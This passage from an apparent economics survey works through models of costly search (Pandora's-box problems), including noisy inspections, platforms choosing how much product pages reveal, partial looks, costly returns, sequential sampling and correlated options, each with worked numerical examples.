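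Other kinds of noise can work in either direction depending on the fee. Zhou compares uniform posterior means with a less informative, triangular distribution, in which most results are near the average and few are near 0 or 1. At a fee of 0.08, the searcher continues 60 per cent of the time with the better information and 51 per cent with the worse. At a fee of 0.01, the figures are 86 and 88 per cent. When inspections are that cheap, she stops only if the result is close to the best possible, and better inspections produce such results more often. The effect reverses at a fee of 2/81, or about 0.025. (The paper prints 1/81, but its own formulas give 2/81.)

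Zhou also gives a condition under which better information always lengthens search. Better information must increase the gain from another inspection for a searcher whose best result so far is at a given percentile of the results, and this must hold at every percentile. A mean-preserving spread alone does not guarantee this, as the triangular example shows.

### Every pattern of search that information can produce

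Sato and Shirakawa reverse the question. They fix the options' possible values and inspection costs, and ask which patterns of search (the probabilities of inspecting each option) could arise from some set of inspections, whether clear, noisy or useless. In their main model, each option is worth either a low value L or a high value H, and the odds and the inspection cost can differ between options, as can the quality of inspection. The searcher has no fallback.

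With only two possible values, an inspection can produce any distribution of posterior means between L and H that averages to the option's prior mean. For the two options worth 0 or 1, let v₁ and v₂ be the probabilities that she inspects each. The possible patterns are all those in which neither probability exceeds 1 and

1 ≤ v₁ + v₂ ≤ 11/6.

The lower limit is one inspection because she must open something. At the upper limit, she always opens one option and opens the other five times out of six. Full information gives an average of 1.5 inspections, in the middle of the range. With more than two options, the possible patterns form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. At each corner, the searcher follows a fixed order, continuing as often as possible up to some point in that order and as rarely as possible after it.

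A single set of inspections can produce all of these patterns. In the example, that set has posterior means of 0.4 and 1. In general, let m be the highest value of mean minus fee among the options. Each inspection has at most three possible results, L, m and H, with probabilities that make every reservation value equal to m. The searcher is therefore indifferent about the order of inspection, and whenever her best result is exactly m, she is also indifferent between stopping and continuing. Sato and Shirakawa choose the probabilities to make this second tie as likely as possible. How the searcher breaks the ties determines which pattern appears.

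This set of inspections also gives her the lowest payoff that any information could. She can always get m by opening the option with the highest mean minus fee and taking it whatever she finds, and here she gets exactly m. The fees use up the whole benefit of what she learns, so she does no better than if she learned nothing.

The construction requires the options to be similar enough that any of them could come first under some inspections. It also relies heavily on indifference. But Sato and Shirakawa show that if the options meet the similarity requirement by some margin, a slight change to the inspections can make the searcher strictly prefer a plan arbitrarily close to any chosen corner. The step from 32 to 34 per cent in the example is such a change.

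Better odds or higher fees narrow the range of possible patterns when all the options are alike. For example, raising the fee from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the highest possible chance of a second inspection from 5/6 to 5/7. When the options differ, improving the less attractive one can widen the range.

### How often she must continue

Suppose the second option has a reservation value of z and the searcher inspects the first option first. However its inspection works, the chance that she continues is at least

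1 − (μ₁ − c₁ − L)/(z − L),

where μ₁ is the first option's mean and L its lowest possible value. The bound applies when z is at least μ₁ − c₁, and it assumes that she stops whenever she is indifferent.

The bound holds because an option is inspected first only if its reservation value is at least z, which means E[max(Y₁ − z, 0)] is at least c₁. The posterior mean Y₁ equals min(Y₁, z) + max(Y₁ − z, 0) and has average μ₁, so the average of min(Y₁, z) is at most μ₁ − c₁. That average is also at least L plus (z − L) times the chance of stopping, because min(Y₁, z) equals z whenever the result is good enough to stop and is never below L. The chance of stopping is therefore at most (μ₁ − c₁ − L)/(z − L).

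For the options worth 0 or 1, μ₁ − c₁ is 0.4. If the second option's reservation value is 0.6, the searcher must continue at least 1 − 0.4/0.6 = 1/3 of the time. An inspection of the first option with posterior means of 0 (probability 1/3), 0.6 (5/12) and 1 (1/4) achieves this minimum. Most of the results she accepts are only just good enough, which lets her stop as often as possible, but a 1 is still likely enough to justify inspecting that option first.

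The chance of continuing is also at most 1 − c₁/(H − z). A result can exceed z by at most H − z, so for the first option to be inspected first, results above z must occur with probability at least c₁/(H − z).

| Second option's reservation value | Lowest chance of continuing | Highest chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| 0.8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A searcher can therefore stop after the first option every time only if z is no higher than μ₁ − c₁. For the renter, the near flat's mean minus its fee is $670, below the far flat's reservation value of $820, so she will sometimes view the far flat however the near flat's viewing is garbled. If she still starts with the near flat, she views the far one at least 36 per cent of the time.

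### Platforms that choose what shoppers see

Sato and Shirakawa apply their result to online platforms that earn money when shoppers visit product pages. These platforms can influence how much a visit reveals. Amazon, for example, limits the length of product titles, lets sellers list key features in up to five bullet points, and uses AI to summarise customer reviews.

In the 0-or-1 example, a platform paid for each visit would choose the inspections with posterior means of 0.4 and 1, and would want shoppers to continue whenever they were indifferent between continuing and stopping. Each shopper would make 1.83 visits on average, compared with 1.5 under full information and one if the pages revealed nothing. Her payoff would be 0.4, compared with 0.6 under full information. More generally, whatever pattern of visits a platform wants, it can achieve its aim with inspections that give shoppers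 the lowest possible payoff. But a platform that wanted exactly 1.5 visits in this example could do equally well with full information, without harming shoppers.

When some pages earn more per visit than others, the platform prefers shoppers to start with the page that has the highest ratio of revenue per visit to inspection cost. A low inspection cost makes a page a better starting point because the platform can make shoppers more likely to continue inspecting after visiting it.

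Platforms may also earn commissions on sales. Sato and Shirakawa extend the result to cover which option the shopper finally takes, provided that the mean minus the fee is the same for every option. In the example, suppose she visits seller 1 first and continues after a poor result. Both results are 0.4 with probability 25/36, and she is then indifferent between the two products. Depending on how she breaks that tie, seller 1 makes between 17 and 86 per cent of the sales from the same visits.

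This extension also applies to options with more than two possible values. The posterior means must then form a mean-preserving contraction of the values, which restricts what an inspection can do. For two options uniform between 0 and 1 with a fee of 0.08, the chance of a second inspection has the widest range when an inspection shows only whether the value is above 0.84. The posterior means are then 0.92 and 0.42, and the chance of a second inspection can be anything from 0 to 84 per cent. The searcher gets 0.42 on average, compared with 0.528 under full information.

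All of these results depend on mandatory inspection. If the shopper in the 0-or-1 example could buy a product without visiting its page, she would do so and get 0.5, since inspecting either product first would give her at most about 0.48. The platform would then receive no visits. Sato and Shirakawa mention optional inspection as a possible extension but do not solve it.

### What an outsider can infer from the record

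Economists who estimate search costs from browsing data usually assume that a visit reveals everything about a product. Sato and Shirakawa show how much the conclusions depend on this assumption. Suppose every product is worth either 0 or 1, with the same chance of being worth 1, and four out of five shoppers inspect a second product. If a visit reveals everything, shoppers go on only when the first product is worth 0, so an analyst would conclude that one product in five is worth 1. If visits may reveal less, the same data are also consistent with half of the products being worth 1.

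The record still provides some information about costs. If products have a mean of μ, a share v₂ of shoppers can inspect the second only if

c ≤ (1 − μ)(1 − v₂)/v₂.

With half of the products good and v₂ equal to 0.8, the inspection cost can be at most 0.125. Frequent second inspections rule out high costs, but the data never give a positive lower limit on the cost in this setting. Even when second inspections are rare, shoppers may be stopping early because the pages reveal too little to make another visit worthwhile.

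### When sellers set prices

Sato and Shirakawa also let each seller post a price that the shopper sees before she starts searching. Equilibrium prices can then be random and hard to calculate, even for products with only two possible values. But if the mean value minus the inspection fee is the same for every product, price competition doesn't change which patterns of search and purchase are possible.

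In the 0-or-1 example, suppose each product's posterior mean is either 0.4 or 1, and neither product costs anything to produce. If one seller charges 0.05 and the other charges nothing, the shopper visits the free product first. She finds it worth at least 0.4, and the 0.05 price lowers the other product's reservation value to 0.35, so she never visits its seller. Neither seller can gain by raising its price above zero, and the shopper gets 0.4.

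Full information can leave the shopper worse off once sellers adjust their prices. Each seller could then charge just under 0.8 and still sell whenever its own product is worth 1 and its rival's is worth 0, which happens a quarter of the time, so each must earn at least about 0.2 in equilibrium. The sellers and the shopper can share at most 0.6 after inspection costs, so she gets at most 0.2. Here the quality of the inspections is fixed before the sellers set their prices, whereas in *Attraction versus Persuasion* (2018) the sellers decide how much an inspection reveals.

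## Choosing how closely to inspect each option

So far, each inspection has had a fixed cost and a fixed quality, but a searcher can often decide how thoroughly to look. Economists treat this choice as three separate problems. In the first, the searcher can take a cheap partial look before deciding on a full one, as when the renter telephones a neighbour of the far flat before deciding whether to travel there. In the second, she can take repeated noisy samples, as when an employer interviews a candidate again because the first interview settled little. In the third, she chooses how precise a signal to get, and more precision costs more, as when a shopper keeps trying out a bicycle until she feels sure about it. In all three, how much attention the second option gets depends on what the searcher already has.

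### A cheap look before a full one

In *The Pandora's Box Problem with Sequential Inspections*, Aouad, Ji and Shaposhnik (2025) let a searcher open an option fully for a fee c^F or partially for a fee c^P. A full opening reveals the option's value X, while a partial opening reveals only its type T, which is a clue to X. She must still open an option fully before she can take it, so a partial opening helps her by showing when a full one is not worth the fee.

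Suppose the renter must view a flat before taking it, but can first phone a neighbour of the far flat at a cost of $5. She learns as much from the call as she did from the Sunday viewing in the earlier example. The neighbour complains half the time if the flat is noisy and never if it is quiet, so the renter hears a complaint one time in four. Viewing the flat still costs $40.

The reservation value for a full viewing is $820, as before. It rises to $840 if she has telephoned and heard no complaint, and falls to $260 if she has heard one. The call has a reservation value of its own, z^P, at which she is indifferent between telephoning and stopping:

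c^P = E[max(E[max(X − z^P, 0) | T] − c^F, 0)].

The inner expression is the gain from a full viewing once she knows the type, and the outer zero is there because she can cancel the viewing. For the far flat, z^P is $830. A further threshold, s, is the payoff at which she is indifferent between telephoning first and viewing the flat immediately:

c^P = E[max(c^F − E[max(X − s, 0) | T], 0)].

The right side is what she saves, on average, by cancelling viewings that would not repay their fee. Here s is $280.

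| Best payoff she already has | Best choice |
|---|---|
| $280 or less | View the far flat immediately |
| Between $280 and $830 | Telephone, and view the flat only if there is no complaint |
| $830 or more | Keep what she has |

If the near flat is noisy, she has $400 and should telephone. The call costs $5 and saves a $40 viewing one time in four, so her expected payoff rises from $610 to $615. The option to call also lowers her chance of viewing the far flat from 50 to 37.5 per cent. But if she already had something worth $825, it would make a viewing more likely, because she would otherwise ignore the far flat but would now telephone and then view it three times out of four.

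This second effect can be large, as Aouad and colleagues' example of a job candidate shows. The candidate has a 1 per cent chance of being exceptional, in which case he is worth 2 to the firm. Otherwise his value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An onsite interview costs 1/3, and a short online one that reveals whether he is exceptional costs 1/300. If the firm could interview only onsite, it would ignore him once it had someone worth more than about 0.20. With the online interview available, it ignores him only if it has someone worth more than 1.33. A firm that already has a candidate worth 1 should interview him online and invite him onsite only if he is exceptional, which happens one time in a hundred. A firm that has nobody should skip the online interview, because it would invite him onsite whatever the result.

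Aouad and colleagues prove that the stopping rule extends to any number of options: the searcher should stop exactly when the best value she has is at least as high as every remaining reservation value, for both full and partial looks. If the highest remaining reservation value belongs to a full look, she should take that look. If it belongs to a partial look, there is no equally simple rule, because a full look may still be better, as it is for the firm that has nobody.

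### Two identical options, two kinds of look

A searcher may do best to treat two identical options differently. Suppose each contains either a prize of 100 or nothing. Half of options are promising and contain the prize with probability 0.9, while the rest contain it with probability 0.3. A partial look costs 2 and shows whether an option is promising, and a full look costs 20.

If there were only one option, the partial look would be useless, because even an unpromising option is worth 30 on average and she would open it anyway. With two options, she can use a partial look to decide which to open first. She should look partially at one and open it fully if it is promising. If it is not, she should open the other fully, with no partial look, and return to the first only if the other is empty. This gives her 57 on average, compared with 56 if she uses only full looks. Her chance of opening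 the second option also rises from 40 to 55 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues prove that, for any number of identical options with two types and a single possible prize, the best plan is to take partial looks while the number of untouched options is above some cutoff, and then open the remaining ones fully. In the example, the cutoff is one.

When the options differ, finding the best plan is NP-hard. A committing policy simplifies the problem by fixing in advance whether the searcher's first look at each option will be partial or full. The best committing policy achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible payoff. In Aouad and colleagues' simulations, their rules were enough to identify the best action in more than 92 per cent of situations on average.

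### Checks in a fixed order

The difficulty comes from having two ways to begin inspecting an option. If each option has only one series of checks, a single number per option is again enough. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) studies shoppers, possibly assisted by AI agents, who put sellers through a series of pass-or-fail checks. A shopper can buy only from a seller that has passed every check available before purchase.

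Suppose a host needs a caterer. A suitable one is worth $1,000 to her and charges $400. Checking the date costs $10, checking the menu costs $60, and a caterer passes each check half the time. She would have to check four caterers' dates and two caterers' menus, on average, to find one who passes both. The index is therefore

1,000 − 400 − 4 × 10 − 2 × 60 = $440.

If the caterer passes the first check, the index rises to $480, because the host has already paid for that check. If he passes the second, it rises to $600. A rival who charges $450 and faces the same checks starts at $390, so the host contacts the rival only if the first caterer fails a check, which happens three times in four. Lucier and colleagues prove that, in general, a shopper who can switch back and forth between half-checked sellers loses nothing by finishing with one before starting on the next.

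### Ordering first and returning later

A shopper can also inspect a product by having it delivered. In *Optimal Search with Costly Returns* (Ertner, 2026), she can either inspect a product before taking it, as in Weitzman's model, or take it first and inspect it at a lower cost. If she takes it first and doesn't keep it, she must pay a return cost r.

Ertner simplifies the second method by treating the return cost, r, as spent when the shopper orders and refunded if she keeps the product. Ordering then works like an ordinary inspection that costs r more and reveals a value r higher.

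Suppose a phone is equally likely to be worth $300 or $100 to her after its price. Testing it in a shop costs $30, ordering it costs $5, and returning it costs $60. Solving 0.5 × (300 − z) = 30 gives a reservation value of $240 for the shop visit, and solving 0.5 × (360 − z) = 65 gives $230 for ordering. She should order the phone if she already has an option worth less than $150, go to the shop if that option is worth between $150 and $240, and do neither if it is worth more than $240.

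The return cost can lead her to keep the worse product. If she already has something worth $140, orders the phone and finds it worth only $100, she keeps it, because sending it back would leave her with $80.

Suppose there are two such phones and no other alternative. If only one were available, she would order it. With two, she should test the first in the shop, buy it if it is worth $300, and otherwise order the second. This gives her $217.50 on average, compared with $215 if she orders the first phone. Ordering is the better method when she is likely to keep what arrives, and she is more likely to keep the last phone than one she may still replace. Ertner proves that, for a given sequence of inspections, a shopper becomes more willing to inspect a product by having it delivered as fewer alternatives remain.

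Doval's problem is the limiting case in which the cost of inspecting after delivery falls to zero and the return cost grows without limit. Ordering then becomes the same as taking an option uninspected, and the payoff at which the shopper switches methods becomes the backup value. If the shopper can inspect an option only by having it delivered, Pandora's rule applies to the adjusted costs and values.

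### Repeated samples of one option

If results are noisy and the searcher can sample the same option again, she has to decide after each result whether to continue. Suppose an option is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, her fallback is worth 0.5, and each sample is right four times in five. She may take the option at any time. If a sample costs 0.05, she should take one and act on it. If it costs 0.02, she should continue until the numbers of good and bad results differ by two. Her probability that the option is worth 1 is then either 0.94 or 0.06. These two probabilities are her stopping boundaries, and they move further apart as the cost of a sample falls.

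A second uncertain option makes the problem harder because, as *Parallel Search for Information* (2019) explains, choosing one option means giving up another that the searcher could also have learned more about. In *Optimal learning before choice*, Ke and Villas-Boas (2019) solve a case with two uncertain options and a known fallback, in which the searcher can buy many signals about each uncertain option. They find that she considers an option, for learning or adoption, only if its expected payoff is above a threshold.

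### Taking the option she has not sampled

Austen-Smith and Martinelli (2018), in *Optimal exploration*, study options that are each worth 1 or 0, where every sample is correct with probability q and costs c. Let p₁ be the chance that the leading option is good and p₂ the chance that the second is. If the searcher has time for only one sample, and sampling could change her choice, it makes no difference which of the two she samples. Leaving aside discounting, her expected payoff before the fee is

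q(p₁ + p₂) − (2q − 1)p₁p₂.

If she samples the leading option, she keeps it after good news and switches after bad news. If she samples the second, she switches to it after good news and otherwise takes the leading option. With p₁ = 0.6, p₂ = 0.3 and q = 0.8, either sample gives an expected value of 0.612 before the fee. This is 0.012 more than the 0.6 she could have without sampling, just enough to justify a fee of 0.01.

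If she has time for two samples, starting with the second option is slightly better than starting with the leading one (0.6462 against 0.6456), because she is less likely to need another sample. She can stop after a bad result from the second option, which happens 62 per cent of the time, or after a good result from the leading option, which happens 56 per cent of the time. When she starts with the second, she more often than not takes the leading option without having sampled it.

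Without discounting, the decision-maker should start with the leading option if she is optimistic (p₁ + p₂ > 1), because good news about that option is likely to end the search quickly. If she is pessimistic (p₁ + p₂ < 1), she should start with the second option, because bad news about it is likely to end the search quickly. Impatience favours starting with the leading option. If the two beliefs are close enough, either order works, because she stops after one sample either way.

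Austen-Smith and Martinelli also show that no index can rank the options. A third option can determine which of the first two the decision-maker should sample, even if she does not plan to sample the third next, because it becomes relevant if the leading option disappoints. In an example with three options, time for three samples and a fee of 0.002, they tabulate the best first step for every combination of beliefs. She should choose immediately for 51 per cent of combinations, sample the leading option first for about 38 per cent, and sample the second option first for under 2 per cent. For nearly all the rest, she can start by sampling either.

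Samples can also be too expensive to be worthwhile at any belief. Without discounting, this happens when c is at least (q − 1/2)/2. That limit is 0.15 for samples that are right four times in five, and it rises only to 1/4 as samples become nearly perfect.

### When attention moves to the second option

In Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2021), *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information*, the searcher learns continuously and can divide her attention between sources. When she has two options with normally distributed values, her optimal strategy is to give all her attention to the more uncertain one until a date she can calculate in advance, and then divide it equally between the two.

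Suppose the options' values are independent, with variances of 6 and 1. After T units of attention, an option's variance falls from v to 1/(1/v + T). The searcher wants to know which option is better, so she wants to reduce the variance of the difference between them. A little attention reduces it in proportion to the square of the option's own variance, so at the start the first option is 36 times as informative as the second. It remains the better source until its variance has fallen to 1, which takes 5/6 of a unit of time. The general formula is

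t* = (v₁ − v₂)/(v₁v₂ − k²),

where k is the covariance between the two values. If k is 2, t* is 2.5, because attention to the first option also reduces her uncertainty about the second.

The date does not depend on how good either option looks, what she has learned so far or the cost of time. This is because preparing for an early decision never leaves her less prepared for a later one. The best way to divide a longer period gives each option at least as much attention as the best way to divide a shorter one, so she can follow a single schedule and be as well informed as possible whenever she stops.

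However, her stopping time does depend on the results. She decides as soon as the expected difference between the options is large enough, and if this happens before t*, she has paid no attention to the second option. If she is equally uncertain about both at the start, t* is zero, and she attends to both if she learns at all.

In Wald's problem with two hypotheses, the difference a searcher requires before stopping stays constant. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) studies a searcher who does not know how far apart the options are. If neither looks clearly better after a long time, they are probably almost equally good, and she has little reason to continue. The difference she requires therefore shrinks towards zero over time, and quick decisions are more often correct than slow ones. Liang and colleagues extend this result to options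 that are linked or unequally uncertain. So a searcher who chooses before her attention reaches the second option is at least as likely to be right as one who chooses later.

### Looking for proof of one option or the other

The fixed date depends on how information arrives. In *Optimal Sequential Decision with Limited Attention*, Che and Mierendorff (2016) suppose that exactly one of two options, A or B, is right, and that evidence comes as conclusive proof. At each moment the searcher can look for proof of A, look for proof of B or divide her attention. If she looks for proof of the right option, she finds it after a random delay. The longer she looks for proof of one option without finding it, the more confident she becomes in the other.

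The decision-maker should choose what evidence to look for based on her current beliefs. If she is nearly certain which option is right, she should choose it at once. If she is fairly confident in option A, she should look for proof that B is right, because proof for A would not change her choice. If she is very unsure, it can be better to look for proof that the likelier option is right, since ruling out the other would take a long time.

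In one of their examples, choosing A correctly is worth 1, choosing B correctly is worth 0.7, and choosing either one wrongly is worth −0.5. Finding proof of the right option takes one unit of time on average, and the discount rate is 2/3. The searcher should look for evidence only if she thinks the chance that A is right is between about 0.20 and 0.70. If she starts at 0.6, she should look for proof of B for at most 0.43 units of time. She has a 14 per cent chance of finding it. Otherwise her belief in A reaches 0.70 and she chooses A without having looked for evidence in its favour.

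If the discount rate is only 0.3, she will learn over a wider range of beliefs, from about 0.11 to 0.82, and near the middle she looks for proof of the more likely option. If no proof of A arrives, her belief in A falls until it reaches 0.41. She then divides her attention equally and waits for proof of either option. The option that gets her attention in Che and Mierendorff's model therefore depends on her current beliefs, whereas the only part of her beliefs that affects Liang and colleagues' fixed date is her initial uncertainty.

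### A signal of any precision

*Search and Competition with Flexible Investigations* (Jain and Whitmeyer, 2021) models a shopper who searches among many similar sellers and chooses how closely to inspect each product. Her first visit is free and each later one costs c. When she arrives, she sees the price p and then examines the product's features one at a time, such as a bicycle's colour, seat shape and handlebar angle. Examining each feature costs a little and slightly raises or lowers what she expects the product to be worth.

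This process is equivalent to a single choice of a distribution of posterior means. If a product is worth μ on average, she can choose any distribution with an average of μ, at a cost of κ times its variance. The learning cost κ is higher if features cost more to examine or reveal less.

Let a be the most she could get without buying from this seller, either by visiting another or by giving up. Her best signal has only two possible results:

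- a high one, a + p + 1/(4κ), after which she buys;
- a low one, a + p − 1/(4κ), after which she leaves.

Learning more is worthwhile only between these values. The results must average μ, so the high one has probability 1/2 + 2κ(μ − p − a). If μ is already outside the range, she learns nothing and either buys or leaves immediately, much as under optional inspection.

Suppose μ = 0.5, p = 0.1, κ = 1 and c = 0.01. The whole search is worth 0.56 to her, so moving on to another seller is worth a = 0.55. She examines each product until its expected value reaches 0.9 or falls to 0.4. It reaches 0.9 one time in five, so she goes on to a second seller 80 per cent of the time and makes five visits on average.

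If a second visit would be worth less than its cost, she stops after the first seller even when the result there is bad. This happens when μ − p is below √(c/κ) − 1/(4κ). With κ = 1 and c = 0.04, the threshold is −0.05. If the average product is worth 0.1 less than its price, she still uses her free first visit to learn, and buys 30 per cent of the time. After a bad result she stops, because another visit would be worth only 0.0225 to her and would cost 0.04. If μ − p is below −0.25, she doesn't learn even at the first seller.

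### Why search costs and learning costs affect prices differently

The sellers in Jain and Whitmeyer's model choose their prices, which shoppers discover only when they visit. If the other sellers charge p̃ and shoppers are willing to search on, a seller who charges p sells to each visitor with probability

2κ(p̃ − p + √(c/κ)).

Multiplying this by p and finding the best price for a seller whose rivals charge the same gives an equilibrium price of √(c/κ). Each visitor buys with probability 2√(cκ), so a seller earns 2c per visit. The table shows the results when the average product is worth 0.5.

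| Search cost c | Learning cost κ | Price | Chance of buying on a visit | Seller's profit per visit | Shopper's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.4725 |
| 0.04 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.4025 |

Higher search costs raise prices because they discourage shoppers from leaving. A shopper who has found a few disappointing features keeps examining the product instead of going elsewhere. If search cost nothing, she would leave at the first bad sign, and no seller could make a profit.

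Higher learning costs make shoppers more sensitive to price, which leads sellers to charge less. A price increase reduces the chance of a sale by 2κ times the increase, so a seller loses more customers by charging more when κ is high. The lower price and the higher chance of a sale offset each other exactly, so profit stays at 2c.

More expensive learning therefore hurts the shopper directly, but she gains from the lower price. Raising κ from 1 to 4 leaves her worse off when the search cost c is 0.01 and slightly better off when c is 0.04. As long as shoppers continue to search, a small increase in κ helps them when cκ is above 1/16.

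A higher cost of learning, κ, can also either discourage or encourage visits to a second seller. In equilibrium, shoppers visit another seller only if μ, the average value of a product, is at least 2√(c/κ) − 1/(4κ). Suppose c is 0.04 and μ is 0.155. Shoppers who get a bad result visit another seller if κ is 1 or 4, but not if κ is 2. At 2, learning is costly enough to reduce the value of another visit, but prices have not yet fallen enough to make up for it.

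These results assume that the shopper sees the price before she starts learning about the product. If she sees it only afterwards, sellers randomise their prices and she is worse off, because she has to decide how much to learn without knowing the price. In later work on two sellers, Albrecht and Whitmeyer find that making it easier to learn about products can harm shoppers when learning is already easy, because sellers can then take more advantage of what shoppers have learned.

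## Linked options and unknown odds

Pandora's rule depends on two assumptions that often fail: that inspecting one option gives the searcher no information about the others, and that she knows the odds for each. Sato and Shirakawa keep the first because, in general, they could not derive the best plan without it. With only two options, though, the searcher can often still work out the plan by hand. Suppose she must inspect an option before taking it, has inspected the first, and could already take a payoff of y. She should inspect the second if

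E[max(X₂ − y, 0) | first result] > c₂.

This is the earlier test with updated odds. The second option's reservation value now changes with what she finds at the first.

### Two flats in the same street

The renter is considering two flats on a street she does not know. Each is worth $600 to her if she likes both the street and the flat, $400 if she likes only one of them, and $200 if she likes neither. She thinks she has a 50% chance of liking the street and a 50% chance of liking each flat, all independent of one another. A viewing costs $50 and tells her whether she likes the street and that flat. Her present room is worth $410 to her.

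Before she views anything, each flat has a reservation value of $400 and a one-in-four chance of being worth $600. After she views one, the other flat's reservation value rises to $500 if she likes the street and falls to $300 if she dislikes it.

| What she likes | Value of the first flat | Second flat's reservation value | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The street and the flat | $600 | $500 | Takes the first flat |
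| Only the street | $400 | $500 | Views the second flat |
| Only the flat | $400 | $300 | Stays in her room |
| Neither | $200 | $300 | Stays in her room |

The first flat is worth $400 in both middle rows, but she inspects the second only if she likes the street. So knowing the first flat's value is no longer enough to decide whether to stop, and she also needs to know why it has that value.

The link also makes the first viewing worthwhile. If there were only one flat, viewing it would be worth $47.50, less than the fee. With two, she also has a one-in-four chance of liking only the street, in which case the second viewing is worth $45 after its fee. This raises the value of the first viewing to $58.75, so she should go. If the flats were in unrelated streets, both reservation values would stay at $400, below the value of her room, and she should view neither.

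Ke and Lin (2020), in *Informational Complementarity*, solve a general version of this problem. Product i is worth uᵢ + X + εᵢ, where uᵢ is its average value after its price, X is an attribute that both products share, and εᵢ is peculiar to product i. The fallback is worth 0. A shopper who has inspected product i and learned X and εᵢ should go on to product j if

uⱼ + X + ε* ≥ max(uᵢ + X + εᵢ, 0),

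where ε* is the reservation value of the peculiar part alone. Since X raises or lowers both products equally, it matters only in the comparison with the fallback. If the renter had no room to go back to, her opinion of the street would not affect whether she viewed the second flat.

Ke and Lin's main result is that a lower price for one product can increase sales of its rival. Suppose the second flat's rent is so high that the flat is worth only $300 to the renter on average. She then views neither flat. If its landlord cuts the rent by $50, the second flat becomes good enough that finding out about the street is worthwhile. She views the first flat, which still looks better, and takes it one time in four. If he cuts the rent further, until his flat looks slightly better than the first, she starts with his and takes the first flat only one time in eight.

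The effect occurs only if the fee is low enough to make a second inspection possible, and the rival product is neither too poor to consider nor good enough to inspect on its own. In this example, the first flat's average value must be between $310 and $410. When sellers set prices, a shared attribute also makes their products less distinct, which pushes prices down. Ke and Lin find that this downward pressure dominates when search costs are very low, but that a shared attribute can raise both prices and profits when search costs are somewhat higher.

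With more products and more attributes, what the shopper learns can also determine which product she inspects next. Gambato (2023) gives the example of a shopper who tries on a red cotton shirt, learns whether she wants red and whether she wants cotton, and uses that to choose the next shirt to try.

### Links that leave a simple order in place

A link between two options can discourage the searcher from trying the second without changing the order in which she should try them. Luo (2024), in *When and Where To Submit A Paper*, studies a researcher choosing where to send a manuscript. Suppose publication is worth 5 to her in one journal and 1 in another. The first accepts 20 per cent of good papers, the second accepts 30 per cent, and neither accepts bad ones. If her paper has a 50 per cent chance of being good, a rejection from the first journal lowers that chance to 44 per cent, and her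 chance of acceptance at the second falls from 15 to about 13 per cent. If submitting to the second journal cost her 0.14 in the same units, she would submit there before the rejection but not after it.

Luo proves that when submission is free and a rejection brings no useful comments, a researcher should try the more valuable journal first, whatever she believes about her paper. Referees' reports can reverse this order. For example, if a report from the more valuable journal turns a bad paper into a good one a fifth of the time, and a report from the less valuable journal does so two fifths of the time, she should start with the less valuable journal unless she thinks her paper has at least a 17/29 (about 59 per cent) chance of being good.

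*Nested search* (2026) covers links that form a tree, in which options on the same branch share whatever the searcher learns on the way to them. An index works here because the problem is a special case of one Weiss solved in 1988. Suppose the renter has to walk down the street, at a cost of $20, before she can view either flat for $50. The walk has a reservation value of about $447, more than the $410 her room is worth, so she should go. If she likes the street, each flat has a reservation value of $500 and she starts viewing; otherwise, she goes home.

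### Perfect links when inspection is optional

If the renter can take a flat unseen, a perfect link between the two flats makes the second viewing worthless, because she learns everything about both from the first. In the original pair, the near flat is worth $1,000 if quiet and $400 if noisy, and the far flat is worth $900 if quiet and $300 if noisy. If both stand above the same road, they are either both quiet or both noisy. The near flat is then always worth $100 more, so even the first viewing is worthless and she should sign for the near flat unseen.

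Now suppose buses run past exactly one of the flats and she does not know which. If she views the near flat and finds it noisy, the far one must be quiet, and she signs for it without going there. She ends up with a quiet flat worth $950 on average, or $920 after the near flat's $30 viewing fee. Under mandatory inspection, she would also pay the far flat's $40 fee half the time, to view a flat she already knew was quiet.

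The second viewing can be worth more when the flats are imperfectly linked than when they are not linked. Suppose the near flat is noisy, and let s be the chance that the far one is quiet. Viewing the far flat gives her a chance s of gaining $500 if she would otherwise keep the near one, or a chance 1 − s of saving $100 if she would otherwise sign for the far one. The viewing is therefore worth the smaller of 500s and 100(1 − s) dollars.

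| Chance that the far flat is quiet | Value of viewing it | Best choice at a fee of $40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | Take the near flat |
| 5% | $25 | Take the near flat |
| 1 in 6 | $83 | View the far flat |
| 50% (no link) | $50 | View the far flat |
| 80% | $20 | Take the far flat unseen |
| 100% | $0 | Take the far flat unseen |

The viewing is most valuable at one in six because the two flats are then equally good on average. With no link, the far flat already looks clearly better than a noisy near one, so she has less reason to check.

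### Many linked options

With two options, the searcher never has to use the first result to decide which option to inspect next, because only one is left. With three or more, the first result might indicate where to look next, and the best plan can become extremely hard to find. Chawla, Gergatsouli and colleagues (2019) gave the first guarantees for this problem in *Pandora's Box with Correlations*. Their searcher wants to minimise the price she pays plus her inspection fees, and she knows how the prices are linked only from past samples. The price of the first option could encode which option is best, and learning such a code would take an impractical number of samples.

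Chawla and colleagues therefore compare their method with the best plan that fixes the order in advance and adapts only the decision to stop. Their method costs at most 9.22 times as much as that plan. Gergatsouli and Tzamos's *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* improves on this with a simpler method, in which the searcher recalculates every reservation value after each box and then opens the box with the best value. This lowers the ratio to 4.428 if she updates only on the fact that she has not yet stopped, and to 5.828 if she updates on the exact price she found. Bansal, Huang and Zhu's *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* (2025) reduces the ratio to 4, the lowest that any efficient method can guarantee unless P = NP.

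None of these guarantees holds for a searcher who maximises value minus fees. Chawla and colleagues proved that no efficient method guarantees her any fixed fraction of the best payoff. The street example shows one way recalculated reservation values can fail. Both values start at $400, below the value of the renter's room, so if she followed them she would never make the first viewing or learn about the street.

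### Learning the odds while searching

Unknown odds link otherwise unrelated options, because the first result changes what the searcher expects of the second. Suppose two options are each worth 1 or 0, an inspection costs 0.2, and the fallback is worth 0.5. If the searcher knows each option has an even chance of being good, the second has a reservation value of 0.6, so she inspects it whenever the first is bad.

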